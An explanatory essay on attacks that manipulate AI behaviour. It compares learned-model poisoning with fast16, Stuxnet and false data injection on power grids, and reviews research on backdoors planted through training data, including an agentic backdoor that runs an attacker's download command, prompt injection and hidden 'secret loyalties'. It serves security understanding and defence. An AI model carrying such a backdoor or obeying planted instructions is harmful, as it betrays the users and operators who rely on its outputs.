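# Cyber attacks on the behaviour of AI systems: from theft and disruption to control

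## Three aims of a cyber attack, and what a learned model changes

An attack on the behaviour of an AI system is a cyber attack that changes what the system does while leaving it running. The attacker may want a bank's fraud filter to pass one thief's payments, or a power company's demand forecast to come out low on a particular day. If the attack works, no files go missing and people keep relying on the system. Manipulation of this kind is older than AI. A learned model is a program whose outputs depend on numbers (weights) set by training on data rather than on rules written by hand. Manipulation takes a different form in such a model because a defender has much less to check the program against.

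Someone who attacks a system usually has one of three aims. *Extraction* means obtaining data, secrets or the model itself, as when a thief copies card numbers from a shop's customer database. *Disruption* means stopping a system or making it useless, as when criminals encrypt a hospital's files so that nobody can open a patient record. *Control* means making a working system act as the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker might get into a company's accounts software and replace a supplier's bank details with his own, so that the software still pays invoices on time but sends some of the money to him.

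Control here refers to an attacker's aim, not to the access gained by breaking in. If an intruder has full administrator rights over a server but uses them only to copy files, the aim is extraction. Attackers also combine aims. Ransomware gangs often copy files before encrypting them, so that they can also threaten to publish them.

Security textbooks tend to start with the properties a defender wants to keep: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay as they should be) and availability (the system works when people need it). Extraction breaks confidentiality and disruption breaks availability. Control breaks integrity, but so do changes that give an attacker no control. The *integrity* entry in the public glossary of security terms kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathers some two dozen definitions, most of them about data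 that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed. One covers alteration that is "accidental or malicious", and none requires the change to benefit an attacker. A failing disk that garbles a column of bank details breaks integrity without any attacker. A vandal who fills the column with random digits breaks it on purpose, but doesn't choose where the payments go. The thief in the supplier fraud, by contrast, chose the new number for what it would make the software do.

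Most of those definitions also miss some cases of control, because they concern stored or transmitted data, and an attacker can sometimes gain control of a learned model without altering any data the owner holds. NIST's *system integrity* entry suits that case better, since it describes a system that performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. But it includes accidental manipulation, so it is also wider than control.

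In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply the same three properties to advanced AI. Their example threats are theft of a model's weights, a denial-of-service attack on a data centre, and a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition is met. They argue that integrity gets too little attention. In their account, companies pay to prevent outages because an outage immediately costs them revenue, and the research institute RAND has produced a framework for protecting weights from theft, but integrity had no equivalent. This is a judgement made in support of new policy, and they give no spending figures, though their reasoning about outages seems right.

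### What is inside a learned model

A learned model computes y = f(x, w). The input x is whatever the model receives each time it runs, such as a photograph, a payment or a page of text. The weights are w, the output is y, and f is the code, which combines x and w in a fixed pattern of arithmetic.

In training, a developer searches for w by running the model on many examples, measuring how wrong the outputs are, and having an algorithm adjust the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the developer stops and keeps the result. In use, w stays fixed and x changes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train large general-purpose models in stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training refines it on more specific data, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising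 bad ones. Developers then build the model into a product and often keep adjusting it after release in response to how people use it. So w is fixed while the model produces any single answer, but training and use can overlap over a year.

An invented fraud filter with two weights shows how much hangs on w. It scores each payment as

score = w₁ × (amount in thousands of dollars) + w₂ × (1 if the receiving account is new, 0 if it is old)

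and holds the payment for a human check if the score is above 1. Suppose training has settled on w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.8. A payment of $5,000 to a new account scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the filter holds it. With w₂ at 0.3 the same payment scores 0.8 and goes through, although the code is the same line for line. An attacker could also leave the weights alone and falsify the account's age. The score then drops to 0.5, and the payment goes through again.

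Anyone can see what happened in a model with two weights, but a large language model has billions, and for nearly all of them no engineer could say what the weight does. The code can still be short: Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small language model in a single file of 200 lines of plain Python, without outside libraries. Karpathy, an AI researcher, regards any further code as a matter of efficiency. A programmer could work through all 200 lines in an afternoon and still not know what the trained model will write, because that depends on the documents it learned from. Training the same code on recipes instead of contracts produces a different model.

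Ordinary software can also surprise the people who write it, but it often helps to have a specification, a statement of what correct output looks like. If a program sorts a list, a few lines of code can confirm for any list that the items are in order and none is missing. People train models largely for tasks where nobody knows how to write such a statement, such as deciding which X-ray shows a tumour or which of four hundred alerts deserves a phone call at night. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, call the mapping from inputs to outputs "difficult to specify exhaustively" and add that it may also be probabilistic and shift with context. They claim that the behaviour does not reduce to the code, not that the code no longer matters.

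Some tasks are exceptions because a program can check the model's output. When a model proposes a delivery route, a short script can confirm that the roads exist and add up the distance, which makes it much harder for an attacker to tamper with the result unnoticed. For most other tasks, developers collect cases with known answers and count how many the model gets right, which tests only a sample of its behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne add that security tools can flag a changed line of code, but the effect of a planted training example is spread through what the model has learned and leaves no obvious evidence of tampering.

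### Where an attacker can reach it

An attacker who wants a different y has to get at w, x or f.

An attacker can change w indirectly by poisoning the training data, which means placing chosen examples where the developer will collect them and train on them. Developers of large models gather text from across the public internet, so the attacker may not need to break into anything. However, as Banerjee and Aarne note, the attacker cannot be sure that the examples will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect.

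Someone with access to the finished model can edit w directly or replace the whole file with a model of their own. This requires a break-in, an insider, or a victim who downloads a model from a stranger.

Many more people have access to the inputs. The attacker leaves w as the developer set it and changes x, using a doctored image, a false sensor reading, or text that a language model is meant only to read but follows as an instruction (prompt injection). Allahbakhsh and colleagues give an invented example of an assistant in a security operations centre, the office where analysts watch a company's network for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up reports on known threats and recommends how urgent each alert is. An attacker plants instructions in something the assistant later retrieves, the assistant rates a serious incident as minor, and no human analyst sees it. The system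 has failed at its operational objective, an outcome it must preserve even under attack, without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

A doctored input normally affects a system once, but its effect can last if the system has memory. Many AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps with tools such as a web browser, keep notes for future use. These notes become part of x in later conversations, so a planted entry can keep affecting the agent after the conversation in which it arrived.

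The last thing an attacker can change is f. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, includes attackers who modify the source code of the learning algorithm, for instance through an open-source library it depends on. It also includes attackers who can change nothing and can only send the model queries and look at the answers. This access is enough for several kinds of extraction and disruption, and for some attacks on behaviour.

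### What the attacker wants from the model

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by objective. In an *availability breakdown*, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the model. In a *privacy compromise*, the attacker obtains restricted information. This term covers the model's weights and design as well as personal data, because researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where the rest of computer security says "confidentiality". In an *integrity violation*, the attacker makes the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that aligns with the attacker's own. For generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, Vassilev and colleagues add *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker bypasses restrictions the owner has put on the system, such as a refusal to help with something dangerous.

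Control fits the taxonomy's integrity violation almost exactly, because the second half of that definition requires the model to fail in the particular way the attacker wants. Poisoning the data just to make a model bad at everything counts as an availability violation instead. NIST's glossary defines "integrity" more broadly, to cover any improper change, so readers who move between the agency's documents have to check which meaning applies.

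Misuse technically meets the definition of control, because a person who talks a chatbot out of its restrictions has made a working system act as he chooses. But he also receives the answer himself and knows how he got it. Vassilev and colleagues write that integrity violations let attackers "weaponize the trust" of users, and typical misuse involves no trusting user to exploit. The harm comes later, from what the person does with the answer. Attacks in which someone other than the attacker depends on the output are the harder problem for a power grid or a hospital.

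Attackers can use the same technique for different aims. The taxonomy lists prompt injection under all four objectives, since the same planted text could make an assistant stall, leak a document, give a false summary or drop its restrictions.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish *model sabotage* from *model subversion*, which correspond roughly to disruption and control. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or wasteful of computing power. Subversion embeds behaviour through which the model itself advances the attacker's interests. They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to notice, because developers measure capability all the time and would see a drop. Subversion varies in how hard it is to detect. A political slant in all of a model's answers is also easy to find, by asking it many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it activates only on a trigger, a particular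 input or circumstance, and can stay dormant throughout an evaluation. Hardest of all would be what they call a secret loyalty, where the model schemes for the attacker across many kinds of situations without waiting for a trigger. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for this but might gain them in the near future.

Bad performance alone is a poor guide to whether an attack is sabotage or subversion. In one of Banerjee and Aarne's examples, a military drone works normally until it sees a particular marking, and then fails to engage the target. They class this as a backdoor and therefore as subversion, although the failure by itself resembles sabotage, since the drone does less than it should. Their classification seems right, because the attacker chose when the drone would fail and whom it would spare. By that test, even Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's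 nuclear programme, involved a good deal of control, though they cite it as sabotage.

### Three cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to a single system. Suppose a bank uses a learned model to detect fraud, and three different things happen to that model.

In one version, a criminal steals the bank's model, either by breaking in and taking the weights or by sending queries and building an imitation from the answers. Both are extraction, because the bank's own copy scores every payment exactly as before. Vassilev and colleagues observe that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who knows the weights and design can mount stronger ones. The theft may therefore also be preparation for control.

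Now suppose the attacker crashes the model by sending it inputs that use up computing time, which Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack. The bank still has to do something with payments while the filter is down. If its rule is to let them through, and the attacker knew the rule, then he has disrupted the model and gained control of the payment system. Whether the attack counts as disruption or control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A defender would do well to include the payment system within it.

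In the last version, the model scores every customer properly except one, whose payments always pass. In a bank with a million equally active customers, the fault affects about one payment in a million, far too few to noticeably change the overall accuracy figure. If someone caused the fault deliberately, it is the clearest example of control. An attacker could do so through what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which affects only a few chosen cases.

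The error alone does not show that an attacker caused it. Models make lopsided mistakes without interference, and this customer may simply have habits that the training data hardly covered. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as a successful attack only if a defined attacker had a feasible path, the behaviour was observable, and it violated an operational objective. They also ask how often the failure recurs under stated conditions, since one odd output is weak evidence. The bank therefore has to look beyond the scores, at who gains from the error and whether that person could have reached the training data, the weights or the account records. A customer who moves large sums to new accounts every week is worth investigating. If the model had instead kept blocking one customer's train ticket purchases, an ordinary mistake would be the more likely explanation, though someone who wanted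 to harm him could also have caused it.

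## Hidden manipulation before machine learning

Attackers changed the results of working systems, and hid the change, long before banks and power companies relied on machine learning models. Two pieces of malware from the 2000s did this to ordinary software, and in 2009 three researchers worked out how an attacker could do the same to a power grid's monitoring system. These cases show how much an attacker had to know when the target was a program written by hand.

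### fast16 and the altered simulations

fast16 is malware for the Windows computers of the early 2000s. Its two main parts carry compilation dates of July and August 2005, but the first public account of it came only in April 2026, in SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026). Someone had uploaded a sample years earlier to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files past many antivirus products, and almost none of them flagged it.

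The damaging part was a driver, a low-level component that Windows loads at start-up. It sat between the disk and the programs that people ran. When a user opened a program, the driver compared the program's machine code with 101 patterns and altered the code in memory wherever it found a match. Most of the alterations only redirected the program from one place to another, but one block rescaled numbers the program was working on, so that the program finished normally and gave a wrong result.

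To find out which programs the patterns were meant for, SentinelOne ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The best matches were LS-DYNA 970, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese suite for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program that models water. These were only candidates, and an update of 7 May 2026 refined the detection rules but did not establish which programs were the targets. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026), also from May, confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, a similar program that had not been on the list. PKPM and MOHID remain unconfirmed.

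Symantec found three tampering routines, all for simulations of high explosives. Two of them check which mathematical model of an explosive the user has selected. They lower the pressure that the program calculates, but only after a certain quantity in the simulation has reached five times its starting value and the density of the simulated material has then passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it reaches 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze the core. An engineer who used the same infected program to simulate a car crash would have got correct results, so testing it on ordinary problems would not have revealed the tampering. In a learned model, people would call this a backdoor, with the density as its trigger.

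An independent analysis from April, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, had already worked out the shape of the tampering without knowing which physical quantity it applied to. Small values pass through unchanged, larger ones fall along a straight line, and beyond a second threshold the output is flat. Symantec's figures make it possible to put numbers on this. In one LS-DYNA routine, the share of the true pressure that survives falls from 100% at a density of 30 to 1% at 60, so

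share = 1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) / 30.

At a density of 31.5 the program keeps about 95% of the true value, and at 33 about 90%. Some of the AUTODYN settings reduce the value more steeply.

David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks a reduction of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked odd to the engineers on a graph, according to journalist Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zetter Zero Day). But by the formula above, the reduction passes 5% soon after the tampering begins. Symantec is less sure that the change was hard to see. The malware altered single outputs and left related ones alone, so an expert might have noticed that the numbers were inconsistent.

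It is also unclear what the engineers would have concluded. Zetter Zero Day suggests that they may have seen too little pressure, decided that a sound design had failed, and wasted time trying to fix it. Symantec leaves open whether they saw a false failure, a false success or just a strange result. In Symantec's test, the tampered run showed too much compression. If the engineers believed the numbers and changed their design, the attackers had control in the sense used here. If they saw nonsense and stopped trusting the program, the attack was closer to disruption.

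Something of the second kind may have happened. The malware contains separate sets of patterns for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and one set for an older version comes after a set for a newer one. If the sets appear in the order the developers added them, the engineers may have suspected a bug in the newer version and gone back to the older one, and the attackers may then have added patterns for that older version. In that case, the engineers would have noticed the fault without realising that an attack had caused it.

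An engineer who doubts a result can run the calculation again on another computer. fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same local network, so the second computer was likely to give the same wrong answer, which the engineer would have taken as confirmation. Agreement is good evidence only if the second result could have been different, as it could have been if it came from a computer that had never joined the network or from a colleague at another institute. The developers also kept the malware off machines where security software might notice it. This made the sabotage easier to discover, because an uninfected machine on the same site would have given the right answer.

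### How firm is the attribution?

Only a state seems likely to have made fast16. The developers knew which models of explosives mattered and how particular compilers arranged the code, and they seem to have kept up with one group of users for years. Which state is less certain. The best clue is a file from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The file contained instructions for NSA operators on how to react to other malware they might find on a target's computer, and next to "fast16" was the note "Nothing to see here – carry on". So the NSA knew about fast16 and wanted its operators to leave it alone, which is consistent with an operation by either the US or an ally.

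SentinelOne names no state. Zetter Zero Day points to the United States, Israel or another ally. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, is slightly more specific, describing the malware as "probably US in origin".

The case for Iran as the target is also circumstantial. Albright bases it on the timing, the access that the developers needed and the focus on uranium, but says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran "a credible target", a weaker claim than some headlines made. The dates also complicate the case, because US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the malware's compilation date. Albright believes that the work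 continued at a much smaller scale, using computer simulations but no physical tests. If he is right, the simulations would have been an obvious target. None of the published analyses identifies an infected machine in Iran or a design that went wrong because of fast16.

### Stuxnet and the normal-looking plant

The attackers behind Stuxnet, which targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, were working at about the same time as those behind fast16. SentinelOne puts fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, but Zetter Zero Day reports that someone registered internet domains for Stuxnet in November 2005 and that a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in 2007.

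fast16 interfered with a simulation, whereas Stuxnet interfered with process control, the control of machinery. The fullest account is by the industrial security specialist Ralph Langner. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two attack routines, of which the earlier is much the more complex. It went after a system that Iran had built to cope with bad centrifuges.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at very high speed. Iran's model was an old design and its rotors kept breaking, but Iran could build centrifuges faster than they broke. To keep the plant running, engineers added a protection system with valves that cut off any vibrating centrifuge from the rest so that staff could replace it later. When several centrifuges in the same group were cut off, the group's gas pressure rose, and the system opened another valve to let some gas out. A single industrial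 controller, a small computer wired to the sensors and valves, could manage up to 984 centrifuges.

Stuxnet infected these controllers and placed its own code between the plant's program and the electrical signals. Most of the time it passed the signals through in both directions, and the plant ran as usual. When a particular combination of process conditions occurred, the attack began. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop, so operators in the control room saw normal readings. During the replay, the attack code alone controlled the valves and could raise the pressure on the rotors.

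The attackers could have done far more damage. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes Langner's reasoning that they would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller if they had let the pressure rise until the gas turned solid. Iranian engineers would then have found the cause easily. The malware instead monitored the pressure closely, which suggests that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so they would break early, perhaps well after the attack had ended.

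Iran's own centrifuge failures helped to hide the attack. Centrifuges that the system had cut off appeared as grey dots on the operators' screens, and two such dots are visible in an official press photograph from 2008. If rotors at a plant often break, a few more breakages don't point to an attacker. Similarly, the bank in the earlier example would struggle to detect an attack on a fraud filter that already makes odd mistakes.

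The later routine, which changed the speed of the rotors, was simpler, and Langner suspects that by then the attackers cared less about being discovered. He is cautious about what either routine achieved, because nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems that international inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended but much weaker evidence of how many rotors they broke.

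### False readings that agree with each other

Replaying old readings hides an attack poorly if operators can compare them with other readings. A power grid's control centre receives many readings and routinely checks them against each other. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that an attacker who knows how this check works can get past it.

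A control centre can't directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid. It collects readings from meters and calculates the most likely state of the grid from them, which engineers call state estimation. In the simplified linear version, the model is

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e is measurement error. H is a table of numbers that says what each meter should read for a given state. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings normally disagree a little, and the computer picks the estimate x̂ that fits them best. If all the meters are equally reliable, this is ordinary least squares:

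x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz.

The computer then calculates what the meters should have read if x̂ were right, and subtracts this from the actual readings. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold, the computer reports bad data. A broken meter usually triggers this report because its reading is inconsistent with those of neighbouring meters.

Now suppose that an attacker wants to shift the estimate by some amount c, and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

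(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate has shifted by exactly c, but the residual is unchanged, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too. This is also true when the estimate gives some meters more weight than others, and the attacker can make c as large as they like.

In an invented example, a grid has one unknown, x, and three meters. Here H = (1, 1, 2), so two meters read x and the third reads twice x. If the true value of x is 10 and there is no measurement error, the meters read 10, 10 and 20. The estimate of x is (first reading + second reading + 2 × third reading) / 6.

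| What the attacker adds | Readings | Estimate of x | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 11, 11, 22 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 to the first meter only | 11, 10, 20 | 10.17 | 0.91 |

The second row shows the hidden attack with c = 1, where the estimate is wrong by a tenth but the readings agree perfectly. In the last row, the estimate is 61/6, or about 10.17, and the residuals are 0.83, −0.17 and −0.33. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.91.

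Whether 0.91 is enough for an alarm depends on how noisy the meters are. If each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2, a threshold of about 0.49 gives a false alarm on one in twenty sets of untampered readings, and 0.91 is well above it. An attacker with access to the first meter alone could add roughly 0.5 to its reading before reaching the threshold, but this would move the estimate by less than 0.1, so he would need access to the other meters to move it further without raising an alarm.

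In this tiny grid, the attacker needs all three meters. If the owner secures one of them, the attacker can't add anything to its reading, so c has to be zero. Large grids are more vulnerable because each meter depends on only a few of the unknowns. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids. In one with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually set a false value for a chosen unknown by altering 10 meters. To rule out such attacks, the owner would have to protect enough meters to work out the whole state from those meters alone.

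These were simulations, not attacks on a working grid, and they used the linear model, which only approximates how power flows. The attacker also has to know H, which grid companies don't normally publish, and must change the readings before the control centre uses them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong requirements. But they warn that other software uses the estimate to decide how the grid should respond if, for example, a generator fails, and that this software assumes the check has already caught any large errors. The check can miss them because readings that fit together give a residual near zero even if they are false.

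### A forecast from 2015

In *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, a statement to the House intelligence committee, James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, observed that public discussion had focused on attacks that stole information, blocked access to it or deleted it (Clapper, 2015). Most of his own examples were of those kinds, such as the theft of 21.5 million personal records from the US government's personnel office. He wrote that in future "we might also see more cyber operations" that changed information instead, and that officials, executives and investors would make worse decisions if they could not trust what they were reading.

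Clapper said only that manipulation might occur in addition to theft and deletion, though people sometimes read him as predicting that it would replace them. He also noted that an attacker who changes data has to get past an institution's existing checks, such as the monitoring and clearing of trades in financial markets. Stuxnet had been public for five years and fast16 was already a decade old, so the forecast was about how common such operations would become.

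### What an attacker needs when the target is a learned model

fast16, Stuxnet and the false-data attack all depend on detailed knowledge of one target. The developers of fast16 had to find the right instructions in up to ten versions of a program and write replacements that would not crash it. Stuxnet's developers had to know how Natanz had arranged its valves, and an attacker on the grid has to know H. Langner warns against taking too much comfort from this, because the tactics are general even where the code is specific. Still, somebody has to redo much of the work for each new plant.

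A learned model removes part of that work. Someone who poisons training data doesn't have to know which weights will change, or how. He supplies examples of the behaviour he wants, and the developer's training process adjusts the weights to match. An attacker who plants text for a language model to read needs to know even less about its internals, and can often practise on a similar public model.

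A learned model may make it easier for an attacker to produce a wrong number, but he still has to know what effect it will have. Suppose he can make a power company's demand forecast come out low on a given day. This does nothing for him unless the company buys too little power as a result, no engineer overrides the forecast, and the reserves don't cover the gap. To work that out, he has to understand the company about as well as Stuxnet's developers understood the plant they targeted. Attackers who want a physical effect have had this problem with conventional malware too, including Triton, which was built for one make of industrial safety controller.

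How attackers get access varies more from case to case. Someone had to carry Stuxnet into the plant, whereas a model that trains on public web pages, or an assistant that reads incoming email, routinely takes in material from strangers. If a water company trains a model only on its own sensor records, an attacker has to break in or recruit an insider to reach the sensors, the records or the finished model.

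Hiding the change can be easier in a learned model. fast16 had to spread across a network so that a second computer would repeat the error, but every copy of a learned model has the same weights. If the fault is in those weights, running the same input through another copy will normally reproduce it, without the attacker having to infect anything else. Comparing the output with independent data still works. A power company learns the actual demand the next day, so an attacker who wants a false forecast to go unnoticed for long has to explain the difference or keep it small.

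An attacker who poisons a model gives up precision. The developers of fast16 could calculate how far the pressure would fall at any density, and Stuxnet's backers held a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006 before they used the malware. The poisoner can rehearse on a similar model, but he can't be sure that his examples will work the same way in the target.

Hidden manipulation can also be harder for defenders to find in a large learned model, where the condition that triggers it need not appear as a number or an instruction. Two decades after the developers compiled fast16, analysts could take apart its driver of about 44 kilobytes and find both the density threshold of 30 and the instructions that lowered the pressure above it.

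## Planting behaviour through training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a learned model by poisoning the training data with examples that give a different answer when the trigger is present. Training then finds weights that fit both these examples and the ordinary ones.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Planting behaviour through training data is an older idea than today's language models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) traces it to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg put backdoors into neural networks. In the same year, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this with poisoned data alone, without access to the training process.

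Researchers call the average error that training reduces the *loss*. If a share ε of the training examples comes from an attacker, the loss has two parts:

L(w) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(w) + ε × L_poison(w).

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) splits the training loss into two parts. L_clean is the average error on ordinary examples, where the model should give the normal answer. L_poison is the average error on the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger and reward the attacker's answer. The training algorithm can't distinguish the attacker's examples from the rest, so it lowers the total. A model with enough weights can make both parts small at once, because an input either contains the trigger or doesn't.

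For example, suppose the invented fraud filter from earlier has a third weight, w₃, which it multiplies by 1 if the payment's reference line contains a certain odd word and by 0 if not. No honest customer uses the word, so w₃ makes no difference to L_clean. The attacker adds payments containing the word to the training data, all labelled "legitimate", and each one lowers w₃ by 0.01, starting from zero. After 10 such examples, a $5,000 payment to a new account scores 1.2 instead of 1.3 if it contains the word, and the filter still holds it. After 40, it scores 0.9 and goes through. The poisoned payments also shift w₁ and w₂ slightly, but ordinary payments shift them back, so a payment without the word scores about the same as before.

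In this filter, the amount of honest data hardly matters. No honest payment contains the word, so ten million of them leave w₃ unchanged, just as ten thousand do. The result depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In a large language model, by contrast, each weight serves many purposes, so training on ordinary text can disturb what the model learned from the poisoned examples. Still, the filter gives a reason to expect that a very small share of poisoned data might be enough.

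Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. *Attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants. If the poisoned filter judges 9,700 of 10,000 ordinary payments correctly and passes 190 of 200 fraudulent payments that contain the trigger word, its clean accuracy is 97% and the attack success rate is 95%. A careful tester would also run those 200 payments through an unpoisoned filter, because some might pass even without the backdoor. The attacker needs a high success rate, but also needs clean accuracy to stay high, because a drop might make the developer suspicious.

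Such a drop may be too small to notice. A well-trained model is near a minimum of L_clean, where a small change to the weights barely raises the loss. Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth there, poison moves the weights in proportion to ε but raises the clean error in proportion to ε², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The language models they trained on corrupted text did not follow this rule exactly. The damage grew as a fractional power of ε, and the exponent changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They used far more poison than a backdoor needs and did not test any backdoors, so their work is a guide to the damage but not to whether an attack would succeed.

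### What 250 documents did

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned data as the model grows.

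The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). At each size, they used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

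Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers tested the models by having them continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results, which measures how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

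This was disruption that the attacker could trigger. He couldn't choose what the model wrote, and anyone who read the gibberish could see that the model had failed. Such an attack would amount to control only where the failure itself is what the attacker wants, as with the drone that stops working when it sees a particular marking.

Two of their smaller experiments came closer to control. In one, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The switch is harmless, but the output is fluent text of a kind the researchers chose. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after them. In both experiments, the number of poisoned examples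 again mattered much more than their share. For Llama they fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β)),

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61% in a set of 1,000 and 49% in a set of 100,000. Three or four more poisoned examples make up the difference, although the set is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is safer as a summary of their tests than as a forecast for much larger datasets.

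People have drawn broader conclusions from the figure of 250 documents than the experiment supports. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that a backdoor which produces gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

### A planted action

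Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that does tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The planted action was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a single fixed command lets him choose what to do to the machine.

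This is control, because the agent otherwise works normally and its user has no obvious reason to distrust it. One kind of trigger was a file path that included a folder with a particular company's name, which would appear in the victim's own work. With this trigger, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to add to the agent's input. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and agents trained only on clean data never did. General ability barely differed between poisoned and clean models. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one scored 58.3%.

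Hu and colleagues let the agent try each request 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so their success rates aren't comparable with rates for single attempts. If every request had the same chance on each try, a chance of about 8% would be enough to produce the 92.7%. A chance that low may still be enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger.

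The experiment also used far more poison than 250 documents. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the data corresponds to about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries for only 1.4% of requests. That result came from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached just 0.8%, so chance clearly played a large part. The experiment shows that poisoned pre-training data can plant a harmful action, but not that a few hundred documents can do so reliably.

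### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents had about the same effect on models of every size. An attacker with 250 documents had no better chance against a model with 13 billion parameters than against one with 600 million. Banerjee and Aarne cite this experiment as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, but it doesn't show that. Poisoned documents made up a smaller *share* of the larger models' training data only because those models were trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues do argue that attacks get easier as models grow, since a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant the same few documents. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't measure this effect.

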